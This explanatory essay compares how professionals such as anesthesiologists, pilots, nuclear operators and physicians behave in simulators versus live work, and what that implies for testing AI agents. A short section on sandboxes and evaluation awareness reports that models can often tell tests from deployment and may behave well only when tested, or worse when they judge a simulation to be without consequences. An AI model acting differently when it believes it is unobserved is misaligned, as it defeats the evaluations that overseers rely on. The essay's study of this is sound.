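# Human professional behavior in drills and simulators versus real operations, and what it implies for testing AI agents

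## What caution means and what changes between a drill and live work

Pilots, surgeons, soldiers and emergency crews do much of their training outside real operations, some of it in simulators and drills. A simulator is a device or staged setting that imitates the work without its real consequences, such as a replica cockpit or a plastic patient with a pulse. A drill is a practice event with real people and often real equipment, in which only the emergency or the enemy is made up. Employers and licensing bodies use both to teach and to decide who may work. An airline captain who handles an engine fire badly in the simulator must do better in a later session before carrying passengers again.

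This practice rests on the assumption that people act in much the same way in live work, meaning real operations, in which mistakes can hurt people or damage property. AI developers make a similar assumption about AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can use tools and act on its environment, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web, to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. Before giving an agent real work, its developer can try it out in a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which the agent cannot touch real systems.

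A pilot or an AI agent that behaves carefully in a test might be more careful in live work because the stakes are real, or less careful because the grading has ended. How much care an employer or a regulator can expect after the test depends partly on what "carefully" means.

### What counts as caution

Caution is behavior that lowers the chance or size of harm, judged by what people could know at the time and regardless of how worried they feel. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend is incautious even if the road turns out to be empty. Holding back can also be incautious, as when an ambulance driver with a bleeding patient adds to the harm by crawling through empty streets.

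Researchers cannot observe a lowered chance of harm directly, so they need indirect measures. Safety margins are the easiest to quantify, and include the fuel left at landing, the gap to the car in front, and the height at which a pilot gives up on a bad approach. Checks made before acting are another measure. A surgical team may hold a "time out" before the first cut to confirm the patient and the procedure, and *Can We Improve Patient Safety?* proposes a further "step back" during surgery, when the surgeon confirms that the diagnosis matches what the open body shows. An observer can also count how many required rules a person follows.

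Readiness to stop or call for help is harder to count but may matter most when a situation worsens. In ambulance work, *Assessing safety climate in prehospital settings* treats "stop working in dangerous situations" as a separate safety behavior, which includes being willing to speak up when a colleague's action may harm the patient.

These measures can give different results. A crew may read out every line of a checklist without looking at the instruments, which follows the rules but does little for safety. A pilot may comply with every regulation and still land with the legal minimum of fuel each time. A finding that people were "more cautious" in one setting therefore means little unless the reader knows how the study measured caution.

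### Skill, speed and effort are different things

Slow work is not always careful, though it often looks it. A trainee surgeon might take ninety minutes over an operation that normally takes sixty because she has trouble finding the right layer of tissue, yet skip the sponge count at the end and never ask for help. Fast work can be careful. *Time pressure in surgical teams, a help or a hindrance* describes a surgeon known among the nurses for being really fast. At every stage of the operation, he asked whether materials and team members were ready, and he continued only after hearing confirmation.

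Psychologists who study quick decisions use the diffusion model to separate caution from skill. In the model, as *Task Switching* describes it, a person choosing between two answers gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two thresholds. The drift rate, *v*, is the average speed at which useful evidence builds up, and represents efficiency or skill. The distance between the two thresholds, *a*, represents caution, because a person who sets them further apart needs more evidence before answering. A third quantity covers the time needed to take in the stimulus and move the hand.

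If the noise has a standard size of 1 and the person leans toward neither answer, the error rate is 1/(1 + e^(*av*)). The average decision time is (*a*/2*v*) × tanh(*av*/2), where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 toward 1. With time measured in seconds, a person with caution *a* = 2 and skill *v* = 1 makes about 12% errors and needs about 0.76 seconds per decision. If skill falls to *v* = 0.5, decisions slow to about 0.92 seconds and errors rise to 27%. If skill stays at 1 and caution rises to *a* = 3, decisions slow to about 1.36 seconds but errors fall to 5%. Both changes slow the work, but only the second is caution. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* quotes a rule of thumb that makes the same distinction for group averages: where people are slower and also make more errors, the likely reason is a harder task.

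Real work takes longer than a second and offers more than two choices, so nobody can measure *a* directly from an operation or a flight. Slowing down at the right moment is still better evidence of caution than being slow overall. In *'Slowing down When You Should'*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) treat the shift from automatic to effortful work as a possible mark of expert judgment. Their companion paper, *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (2010), concerns how surgeons stay attentive enough to make that shift.

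Effort is also different from caution. A helicopter crew that tries harder than usual to reach an injured climber may fly less cautiously, for example by continuing into worsening cloud.

### Whose safety

Caution can protect the person exercising it, as when a soldier takes cover, or someone else, as when a surgeon pauses before cutting. Often it protects both, as when an airline pilot with two hundred people on board avoids a storm. But protecting oneself can conflict with protecting others. A firefighter who stays outside a burning house keeps himself safer but leaves the occupants at greater risk, and a police officer who fires at the first sudden movement may be protecting herself while endangering a bystander. Evidence that real danger makes people protect themselves more therefore does not show that it makes them more careful with other people's lives.

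### Four differences between a drill and live work

Four of the differences between drills and live work matter for caution: whether the consequences are real, whether people expect an emergency, whether someone is grading them, and how afraid they are.

Real consequences strengthen both the reasons for caution and the reasons against it, and which gain more will vary from case to case. A pilot who descends too low in a simulator hears an alarm and starts again, whereas the same descent in an aircraft can kill everyone on board. But caution in live work also does harm that a drill usually leaves out. Diverting to another airport strands the passengers and costs the airline money, and stopping an operation to re-examine a scan keeps a patient under anesthesia for longer. These harms are certain and immediate, while the accident is only possible. *Can We Improve Patient Safety?* describes how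 surgeons may press on with a failing plan, which can end in surgery at the wrong site.

Pilots also expect different things in a drill than in live work. Few expect an uneventful simulator session. They have reviewed the emergency procedures and are listening for the first odd noise. *The effect of episodic retrieval on inhibition in task switching* reports that people in laboratory tasks demand more evidence before responding when they anticipate a change of task. In live work, months may pass without an emergency, and a warning light is often just a faulty sensor, so an experienced crew may be slower to take it seriously. All of this suggests more caution in the drill. But a trainee who expects an engine failure may take every vibration for one and stop looking for other causes. He may also assume that the instructor has set a problem with a solution, and attempt a rescue that he would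 never try in an aircraft. A crew that gets an unexplained warning in flight can't assume there is a solution, and may simply land.

Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do, from typical performance, which is what they will do from day to day. A maximum-performance situation has three features: people know they are being evaluated, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the period is short enough for them to stay focused. A graded simulator session usually has all three, while an ordinary night shift may have none. The distinction is one of degree, since live work is also monitored, for example by colleagues or flight recorders.

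In psychology, an observer effect is a change in people's behavior that comes from knowing they are being watched. The theory predicts that they will put more effort into whatever the grader appears to reward, which may not be caution. Trainees will complete their checks if the examiner counts them, but they may cut the checks short if the score depends on the time taken or the number of targets hit. Some will put off calling for help because asking can make them look as if they don't know what to do.

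Fear is the hardest of the four to reproduce. It may make people more cautious for themselves, so that they keep further from danger and give up sooner. But it can also damage the abilities that caution depends on. *The Surgical Teams' Perception of the Effects of a Routine Intraoperative Pause* notes that stress may impair a surgeon's technical and mental performance, and that acute stress harms teamwork. A surgeon under stress may forget a check she would never miss in a drill. *Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork* warns that emotion can override judgment under stress, and advises people to stop and think before they act. That advice is harder to follow under fire than in an operating room, and a soldier who fears for his life may spend less time checking whether the person in the doorway has a weapon.

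Each difference can make people more or less cautious, and we can't tell which effect is larger by reasoning about human nature. The differences also tend to occur together. A simulator check session has a grader, an expected emergency, no real consequences and little fear, while a routine flight reverses most of these conditions. If real consequences led pilots to carry ten minutes more fuel and the absence of a grader led them to carry ten minutes less, a comparison of the two settings would show no difference. A difference would appear if a camera were added to the cockpit, because the pilots would again be observed. The effects do not always cancel out, since the results of field exercises differ from combat records.

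### Fidelity and validity

Fidelity is how closely a simulator or drill resembles live work. Physical fidelity covers the look, sound and motion of the equipment. Psychological fidelity covers the demands on attention and judgment and, in the wider sense used here, the emotions that the real task would provoke. A cockpit replica can reproduce every switch without provoking those emotions.

More physical realism does not guarantee more realistic behavior. In *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance*, Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2016) distinguish how closely a simulator physically matches a car from how closely people's driving in the simulator matches their driving in a car. Most researchers in their field consider the behavioral match more important. The paper cites work on sideways motion in which a simulator did better when it reproduced 60% to 70% of the real movement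 than when it reproduced all of it.

Researchers grade how closely behavior in a simulator matches behavior in live work in two ways, a distinction that goes back to Blaauw's *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car* (1982). A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if the measure takes the same value in the simulator as in live work. It has relative validity if the values differ but the order of the conditions, or of the people, stays the same. Some researchers, including Klüver and colleagues, use a stricter definition of relative validity that also requires the gaps between conditions to be the same size in both settings.

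Suppose that pilots in a simulator pass a small storm at an average distance of 20 kilometers and a large one at 30. The table gives four results that a researcher might find in real flights.

| Real flights | Small storm | Large storm | Validity of the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 20 km | 30 km | Absolute |
| Case B | 26 km | 36 km | Relative, on either definition |
| Case C | 26 km | 50 km | Relative, on the looser definition only |
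| Case D | 34 km | 28 km | Neither |

The kind of validity a tester needs depends on the question. An airline can use the simulator in cases A, B and C to learn whether pilots stay farther from large storms than from small ones. To learn whether its pilots will stay 25 kilometers away from a small storm on real flights, it needs case A. In case B the simulator understates the distance by 6 kilometers, which the airline could correct for only after someone had measured real flights.

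Averages can also hide changes in how individuals rank. Suppose one pilot keeps 15 kilometers away in the simulator and 25 in flight, while a colleague does the reverse. The average is 20 kilometers in both settings, so the simulator looks accurate, but an employer who used it to pick the pilot who is more cautious in flight would choose the wrong one.

### The terms for AI agents

For an AI agent, live work is deployment, when real users use a model for real tasks, and the equivalent of a simulator is a sandbox. The sandbox's first purpose is containment. According to the *Sandboxing* documentation from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, an agent's tools often run commands or program code, which very often needs an isolated environment. The institute also recommends realistic tasks and tools, partly because they may make a model less likely to realize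 it is in a simulation.

That realization is called evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, define it as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, separate from a model's tendency to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer. Other researchers also count a model's stated belief that it is in a test. AI models can often tell a test from real use, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes reports of this in both open-weight and proprietary models. As with people, it is unclear whether this awareness makes behavior better or worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

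An approval based on a sandbox test may also go out of date. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), re-assessment has to continue after approval, while the agent operates. Pilots also face repeated checks, but they know when they are in a simulator. An agent may have to work this out from realism cues, which are details in its surroundings that suggest a situation is real and not staged. It can mistake a test for live work, or live work for a test.

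## The same task in the simulator and on the job

The most direct way to learn whether a simulator test predicts behavior in live work is to measure professionals doing the same task in both. Researchers have done this with anesthesiologists, emergency physicians, paramedics, pilots and nuclear plant operators. Most wanted to know whether a simulator was good enough for training or research, and few set out to study caution. They measured glances, messages, time or mistakes, and how useful a result is for judging caution depends on which of these they chose.

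A comparison between the simulator and the job is strongest when the same people handle similar cases in both. If different people take part in each, one group may be more experienced or perform better because of chance or recruitment, and that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the setting. Such a study also can't show whether individuals rank the same in both settings.

### Live emergencies cannot be scheduled

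Researchers can schedule a simulated cardiac arrest, but they have to wait for a real one because they can't cause an emergency in order to study it. *Hands-on time during cardiopulmonary resuscitation is affected by the process of teambuilding*, which reports a trial conducted in a simulator, explains why real arrests are hard to observe. The team forms in the first moments of an unplanned event, so a trained observer would have to be there from the onset.

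Waiting for a serious complication to occur in a real operation takes a long time. If complications like this occur in one operation out of 500, a team that films 20 anesthesiologists for one operation each has about a 4% chance of recording one.

Researchers have found several imperfect ways around this. In anesthesia, they have mostly compared ordinary operations with an ordinary simulated case, which leaves out the situations where caution matters most. In the nuclear industry, they searched plant records for past emergencies that resembled the simulated ones, but the records omit much of what the operators did. In emergency departments, where very ill patients arrive often, supervisors have rated doctors on whatever cases came in, but these were rarely the same as the simulated cases.

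### Attention

*Vergleich des OP- mit dem Simulatorsetting anhand von Beobachtungen* (Manser, 2005) describes a project that compared anesthesiologists' work in the operating room and in a simulator during similar keyhole operations. Observers sorted everything the doctors did into seven activities, including communication, observation, treatment and record-keeping, separately for the start, middle and end of the anesthetic. The simulator sessions included routine cases and incidents. *Simulation versus real-world performance* (Weersink, Hall and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the evidence on activity patterns as showing that physicians work similarly in the two settings.

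An activity pattern shows how people divide their time, which is only loosely related to how cautious they are. Two doctors may both spend a quarter of an operation observing, yet one may treat a small drop in blood pressure at once while the other lets it keep falling.

Eye tracking, a finer measure, does show a difference. In *An investigation into the effects of real vs. stimulated cases and level*, Grundgeiger, Klöffel and colleagues (2017) recorded where 12 junior and 12 senior anesthesiologists looked while putting a patient to sleep, once in a simulation room and once in an operating room. The researchers classified each fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one spot, as monitoring, manual work or other tasks. The doctors gave more of their visual attention to monitoring in the simulated cases and more to other tasks in the real ones. Attention to manual work did not differ, and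 experience made no difference to where the doctors looked.

The same anesthesiologists worked in the simulator and the operating room, so a difference in experience between groups can't explain the result. They may have watched the monitors more in the simulator because they expected something to go wrong and were being more careful. But a plastic patient also shows less than a real one, so more of the useful information is on the screens, and a real operating room has other people and tasks that compete for attention. The fixation data can't distinguish between these explanations. A hospital that used simulator sessions to estimate how much its anesthesiologists watch the monitors would still get too high a figure.

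### Communication

Weller, Henderson and colleagues (2014), in *Building the evidence on simulation validity*, filmed 20 anesthesiologists in a routine simulated case and a simulated crisis, and 17 of them in the operating room. They sorted the messages that matter for teamwork into categories and compared the percentage in each. The percentages did not differ significantly between the operating room and the routine simulation, but the crisis simulation differed from both.

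The percentages describe only the mix of messages. The team coded 400 messages in the operating room, 683 in the routine simulation and 1,419 in the crisis, or about 24, 34 and 71 per anesthesiologist. The doctors may therefore have talked more in the routine simulation than in the operating room, although the length of each recording also affects the count. The participants thought they communicated about as often in the simulations as in comparable real cases.

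A study of 17 people can easily miss a modest difference, so finding "no significant differences" does not establish that there were none. The study shows that a simulated emergency changes how anesthesiologists talk, but without recordings of a real crisis, it cannot show whether a real one has the same effect. Some of the recorded messages may be cautious acts, such as asking a nurse to repeat a dose, but the overall mix of messages does not show whether people asked for confirmation or help sooner in one setting than in the other.

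### Speed

The largest difference comes from nuclear control rooms. In the early 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was supporting a standard for deciding which safety actions a plant could leave to its operators and which it had to automate. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) describes the reasoning. A designer starts with the time by which a safety function must be complete, subtracts equipment delays and the time before the first alarm, and checks whether an operator could act in the remaining time.

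Designers of nuclear plants need to know how quickly operators respond in an emergency. Real emergencies had provided too little data, so researchers timed crews in training simulators and then looked for similar events in plant records. They measured response time from the first sign of trouble to the first correct manual action. According to *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions*, the technical report on the comparison, the plant data was meant to calibrate the simulator results so that engineers could apply them to real plants with more confidence.

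*Response times of nuclear power plant operations* (Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky, 1982) found that experienced operators generally responded faster in the simulator than in the plant records, and that their times varied less. Krois and Haas put the difference at a factor of six to seven for experienced crews at boiling water reactors, one of the two main US designs. At pressurized water reactors, the other design, relatively inexperienced operators seemed to take at least as long in the simulator as in typical plant events. Simulator and plant times were more alike in a later analysis that used records from the plant the simulator copied.

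A gap of that size could lead to a dangerous design. Suppose crews start a backup pump within one minute in the simulator, and they have five minutes to do it. The designer would leave the job to the operators, but if crews in a real plant need six minutes, the pump should have been automatic.

One reason for the difference, Krois and Haas suggest, is that operators in a training session can reasonably expect emergencies and so notice the symptoms sooner. The results of Beare and colleagues fit this. In the plants, the median response time was much longer for events that developed slowly than for sudden ones, but in the simulator it was not. A crew that expects a fault is less likely to overlook a slow leak than a crew on a quiet night. Beare and colleagues also point out that the simulated events lacked the variety of circumstances in which real ones occur, and they thought this explained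 the extreme variation in the plant times.

None of this shows that operators were more cautious in one setting, because a slow operator may have been checking that the alarm was genuine or may not have noticed it. Krois and Haas also report no apparent relationship between response times and error rates in the simulator.

The plant data were also weak. Operators who kept logs by hand typically rounded times to the nearest minute and often wrote the entries some time after the event. A response that took 20 seconds could appear as zero or as a full minute. The researchers had few usable records and did not match the people in them individually with those in the simulator, so differences between crews and plants may account for part of the gap. Krois and Haas call the findings suggestive but not conclusive.

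### Errors

In *Retesting the Hypothesis of a Clinical Randomized Controlled Trial in a Simulation*, Merry, Hannam and colleagues (2017) took a randomized trial from real operating rooms and repeated it in a simulator, which allowed an unusually close comparison of mistakes. Both trials compared conventional anesthetic methods with SAFERsleep, a commercial system designed to reduce errors in giving drugs. The clinical trial covered 1,075 cases. In the simulated one, 40 anesthesiologists at three centers managed two scenarios each. The outcome was errors in giving or recording drugs per 100 administrations.

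| | Simulator | Operating room |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional methods | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| New system | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Reduction with the new system | 48% | 22% |

With conventional methods, the error rate was identical in both settings, which is as close to absolute validity as any of these comparisons comes. The new system reduced errors in both settings, so the simulated trial correctly showed that it helps, but may have exaggerated the benefit. The two reductions differed by an estimated 27 percentage points, with a margin of uncertainty from about −8 to 62. Merry and colleagues conclude that the simulated trial supported the same main finding as the clinical one but did not show an equal effect.

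An error rate depends on skill, attention, caution and the difficulty of the case, so two rates can match even when these factors differ. For example, anesthesiologists might take more care in the simulator but struggle with unfamiliar equipment, and make as many mistakes as they do in real operations. The new system's larger benefit in the simulator also has several possible explanations. Doctors may have followed its safety steps more faithfully there, which would be a difference in caution, or the simulated scenarios may have contained more of the mistakes that the system is good at preventing.

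People can even make more errors on the job because they are being careful about something else. Gateau, Ayaz and Dehais (2018), in *In silico vs. Over the Clouds*, gave 28 pilots a memory task, half of them in a flight simulator and half in a light aircraft over southern France. Each pilot heard 20 recorded messages in the style of air traffic control and repeated the speed, heading, altitude and rate of climb or descent. In the ten easy messages, all four values began with the same two digits, while in the ten hard ones every value was different. After the researchers excluded two pilots from each group for fatigue or technical problems, the simulator group averaged 5.33 errors and the aircraft group 8.25, all on hard messages.

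The memory task had no bearing on safety in either setting, so this result doesn't show that pilots are less careful in the air. The pilots in the aircraft were asked to fly straight and level and only had to repeat the recorded instructions, so a wrong digit could not put them on a dangerous course. A flight instructor sat beside them, ready to take over.

Gateau and colleagues favor an explanation based on mental load, the amount of attention and memory that a person's tasks require at one time. A pilot in a real aircraft has to watch the flight path, the engine and the surrounding airspace more closely than a pilot in a simulator, which leaves less capacity for remembering numbers. Readings from sensors on the pilots' foreheads support this explanation. During hard messages, oxygenated blood in one region at the front of the brain rose more in the aircraft group. In the diffusion model,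 extra load resembles a fall in skill, *v*, rather than caution, *a*.

If the explanation is right, the extra errors may be a sign of caution, since a pilot who forgets a heading because she is looking out for other aircraft is putting the more important task first. The researchers couldn't confirm this because the aircraft had no flight data recorder to show how well the pilots flew.

The result is weakened further because different pilots flew the simulator and the aircraft. The simulator pilots averaged 80 flight hours and the aircraft pilots 44. Less experienced pilots need more of their attention for flying, so the aircraft group might have made some of the extra errors in the simulator too.

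### Supervisors' ratings

Weersink and colleagues compared ratings of how doctors in training at Queen's University in Canada handled simulated and real emergencies. In examinations, the trainees treated up to four simulated patients, each close to death from a condition such as a heart attack or severe bleeding. Supervisors in the emergency department used the same form to rate them on real resuscitations. The main score, called entrustment, is a single judgment that reflects how much supervision the doctor still needs.

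For the 17 trainees with enough ratings, the correlation between the two settings was 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Trainees who did well in the examination tended to do well with real patients, but there were many exceptions.

Average scores were higher in the emergency department (4.19) than in the simulator (3.34), but the doctors may not have performed better there. The trainee and the supervisor chose which real cases to rate, and Weersink and colleagues suspect that this favored cases that had gone well. The real cases also included strokes, seizures and poisonings, which the simulator examination did not. In their written comments, raters in the simulator mostly discussed specific steps, such as how soon the doctor started pacing the heart, while supervisors in the emergency department wrote more about leadership and overall management.

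Raters scored 49 paramedic trainees in simulated cases and with real patients within the same three weeks, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.37. The figure was low partly because ratings based on a few cases are unreliable, and random variation in either score lowers the correlation. Correcting for this statistically raised it to 0.73. The scores were correlated for skills including decision making and communication, but not for practical procedures.

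Ratings like these are useful evidence that trainees who do better in a simulator often do better at work. They are weaker evidence about caution, because a supervisor may give top marks both to a doctor who acts fast and is usually right and to one who stops to check.

### Following rules

Behavior should be easy to compare when the same rule applies in the simulator and in the air. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. If another aircraft comes too close, the system issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend. US crews are expected to obey unless they think obeying would be unsafe, or they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it.

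Airbus cites a study of real flights by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, in which crews did not correctly follow orders from the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) in more than 40% of cases. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) studied the same behavior in a simulator, where airline pilots flew in busy traffic toward Dallas-Fort Worth. But the experimenters urged the pilots to use their best judgment, and that instruction can change how many orders a pilot obeys. The pilots, traffic and instructions all differed from those in the European flights, so any gap in compliance between the two could have several causes.

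Disobeying an order is not always incautious either. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that about 46% of the orders that pilots did not follow came below 3,000 feet, and that in most of these cases the pilot chose not to comply after seeing what appeared to be the other aircraft. A pilot close to the ground who can see the traffic may have good reason to hold the present course, but is in serious danger if the aircraft in view is the wrong one.

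The survey also found that pilots who weren't warned in training that an order was coming tended to react better in live situations. But airlines that train this way may be better at training in general, so simulator experiments that vary the warning are a better test of whether surprise matters.

Nuclear operators' licensing examinations show how one-sided the evidence on rules can be. In *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure Using Simulator*, Gore, Dukelow and colleagues collected the results of US requalification examinations, which operators take in a simulator. The operators failed 45 of the 4,071 critical tasks that examiners graded, or about 1%. The researchers state that the report supports no direct inference about performance in real accidents, which was outside its scope. The 1% also reflects maximum rather than typical performance.

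Krois and Haas report a higher figure from the simulator research, in which crews omitted about 5% of required actions. The two programs counted different things, so the percentages are not comparable, and the difference is not evidence that the pressure of an examination led to more omissions.

### How much risk people accept

Very few paired studies have tried to measure caution itself. Even the broader question of validity, whether simulator scores measure what they are supposed to, gets limited attention. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of simulation-based assessments in which fewer than a third of the studies tried to establish it. The paper's own work comes closer to measuring caution than any of the comparisons above.

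Emergency physicians at hospitals that are not trauma centers have to decide whether to transfer injured patients to a trauma center, which is equipped for severe injuries. A severely injured patient who stays is more likely to die. Transferring someone with a minor injury uses an ambulance and a specialist bed for little benefit. When the physician is unsure, transferring is usually the safer choice for the patient.

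Mohan and colleagues built an online simulation of a busy shift and asked physicians in western Pennsylvania to make decisions as they would at work. The program presented 13 severely injured patients, 13 with minor injuries and 10 with other complaints. Severely injured patients could deteriorate and die if the physician did not treat them. For 38 of the 45 physicians, the researchers also obtained records of real decisions since January 2021. The physicians made nearly all of those decisions before they used the simulation, so taking part can hardly have influenced them.

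The analysis used signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for a wrong decision in much the same way as the diffusion model separates skill from caution. Sensitivity is how well the physician tells severe injuries from minor ones. The decisional threshold is how much evidence of severe injury the physician requires before transferring. Mohan and colleagues calculated the threshold from the patients with minor injuries:

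*c* = ln(share kept / share transferred)

A higher threshold means greater reluctance to transfer. A physician who transfers half of these patients has a threshold of 0, and one who transfers 10% has a threshold of ln(90/10), or about 2.2.

| | Simulation | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Severely injured patients transferred | 84% | About 2 of 9 a year |
| Patients with minor injuries transferred | 37% | About 15 of 579 a year |
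| Median sensitivity | 1.9 | 2.44 |
| Median threshold | 0.47 | 3.38 |

The physicians were much more willing to transfer patients in the simulation than in practice. Taken at face value, this means they were more cautious when nobody could be hurt. A threshold that favors neither kind of mistake is half the sensitivity, about 0.95 in the simulation and 1.2 in practice. The physicians' threshold was below that point in the simulation and far above it in practice.

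But some of the shift in the threshold may come from how common severe injuries were in each setting. Half of the injured patients in the simulation had severe injuries, against fewer than 2% in practice. If a symptom is five times as common in severe injuries as in minor ones, a patient with that symptom has an 83% chance of being severely injured in the simulation, but only about a 7% chance in the real emergency department. A physician who weighed the dangers the same way in both places would send the simulated patient to the trauma center and might well keep the real one.

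Effort may also matter. Physicians can transfer a simulated patient with almost no work, but they have to arrange a real transfer with another hospital. Mohan and colleagues had also cut the available tests and treatments from about 250 in their earlier simulations to 25 so that physicians could decide faster, and they suspect that this reduction in effort distorted the measurement.

These explanations can account for a higher threshold across the whole group, but they less easily explain why the simulation failed to rank the physicians by their willingness to transfer. The correlation between the two thresholds was only 0.22, which is not distinguishable from zero in a group of 38. The correlation for sensitivity reached 0.46 among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, so the simulation partly measured their diagnostic skill.

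The study was small. The researchers wanted 64 physicians, but only a third of those invited enrolled, and the data are compatible with a correlation of up to about 0.5 between the thresholds. Each physician also saw at most 13 simulated patients with minor injuries, so one extra transfer could change the threshold considerably. However, physicians responded consistently to similar cases within the simulation, so random variation is less likely to have hidden a strong relationship. Mohan and colleagues think the tool is good enough for developing ways to improve diagnosis, but they do not yet support using it in place of assessment at work. A hospital would have little reason to trust it to identify physicians who are too slow to transfer real patients.

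## Experiments that change the stakes, the danger or the warning

Simulators differ from live work in many ways, so the emergency physicians' readiness to transfer simulated patients has several possible explanations. Researchers can narrow these down by keeping the task the same and changing one condition, such as whether a choice costs money or whether an opponent can hurt the participant. The tasks that allow this are usually much simpler than professional work, and many participants are students.

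### Lotteries for real and imaginary money

Economists can change the stakes and little else, because they can offer people the same gamble and either pay out or not. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave 212 people at three American universities, most of them students, a list of ten choices between two lotteries. Option A paid either $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B paid either $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, each option had a 10% chance of paying its higher amount. That chance rose by ten percentage points with each choice, reaching 100% in the last.

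| Line | Chance of the higher amount | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

A person who cares only about the average payoff takes Option A on the first four lines and Option B on the other six. Someone who takes Option A more often accepts a lower average payoff for a more predictable result, which economists call risk aversion. The number of times a person takes Option A therefore measures caution, but only with their own winnings.

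Sessions had up to four rounds. In the first, people chose for the small amounts on the list, and the researchers then picked one line at random and paid out the lottery each person had chosen on it. In the second, all the amounts were 20 times larger but imaginary. The third round offered the same large amounts in cash, and the fourth went back to the small ones. Before the third round, participants had to give up their first-round winnings so that this money would not affect the comparison, and all of them agreed. In a few sessions the large amounts were 50 or 90 times the originals. At 90 times, Option A paid $180 or $144 and Option B paid $346.50 or $9.

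The table gives the average number of safe choices among people who chose for both imaginary and real large prizes.

| Size of the large prizes | Small, real (first round) | Large, imaginary | Large, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times (93 people) | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 times (19 people) | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times (18 people) | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Raising imaginary prizes barely changed people's choices, but raising real ones made people much more careful. At 20 times the original amounts, 44 of the 93 people made more safe choices for cash than for imaginary money, 42 made the same number and 7 made fewer. At 90 times, six of the 18 people refused any chance of ending up with $9 and took Option B only on the last line, where it was certain to pay $346.50.

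Economists often assume that multiplying every prize by the same number leaves such choices unchanged. Suppose a woman values money by its square root, so that $4 is worth twice as much to her as $1. On the sixth line, Option A is worth 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 = 1.35 to her and Option B is worth 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 = 1.30, so she takes A. On the seventh line, B is worth more and she switches. If every prize becomes 20 times larger, the values of both options are multiplied by √20, so she still makes six safe choices.

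Holt and Laury's participants did not follow this rule for real money. The researchers fitted their choices with a formula in which relative risk aversion depends on the payoff *x*. This quantity is 0 for someone who cares only about averages and 0.5 for the woman with the square-root rule:

*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)*x*^(1 − *r*), with *r* = 0.269 and *a* = 0.029

With these values, relative risk aversion rises from about 0.3 for a payoff of $2 to about 1.2 for a payoff of $180.

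The result bears on simulator studies, which commonly instruct people to act as they would at work. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had defended using imaginary choices on the assumption that people often know how they would behave in real ones. Holt and Laury concluded that people facing an imaginary choice cannot picture what they would do for high stakes and typically underestimate how far they would avoid risk. If professionals have the same difficulty, a trainee may follow the instruction honestly and still take risks in the simulator that she would refuse at work.

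### How much of the effect survives

Everyone who made choices for large cash prizes had already worked through the list at least once for small ones. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, pointed out that this experience might itself have changed people's choices. They tested this with 178 participants at the University of South Carolina, using real prizes ten times the original size. One group chose only for the larger prizes, and the other chose for the small prizes first.

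Harrison and colleagues estimated relative risk aversion at 0.37 for the small prizes, 0.57 for the larger prizes alone, and 0.74 for the larger prizes after the small ones. Nearly half of the rise from 0.37 to 0.74 therefore came from the order of the rounds, and the rest was a clear effect of the larger real stakes.

Holt and Laury replied the same year with a new experiment at the University of Virginia, in which most participants saw only one list. When prizes were 20 times larger, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.7 to 6.7 for real money, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 for imaginary money. Order can't explain this difference, because the participants in these groups saw only one list.

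The figures for small prizes, 5.7 and 5.6, are almost the same whether or not the money was real. An experimenter who compared only prizes of a few dollars would find no effect of payment, as several have. In *To pay or not to pay*, Brañas-Garza, Estepa-Mohedano and colleagues (2021) gave students in Spain and parents in Honduras and Nigeria a shortened list of five choices, and randomly assigned them to certain payment, a one-in-ten chance of payment, or no payment. In Spain, where the top prize was €10, people made an average of 2.85 safe choices with certain payment and 2.77 with none. The field experiments also showed no difference. In Nigeria the researchers spent the equivalent of about $2.75 on each participant.

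Small prizes may not be the whole explanation. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite 2002 work by Kühberger and colleagues in which imaginary choices matched real ones even for large payoffs. But Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, revisited an older review of many kinds of economic experiment. In 26 of the review's 36 comparisons, imaginary stakes shifted the typical result on at least one measure.

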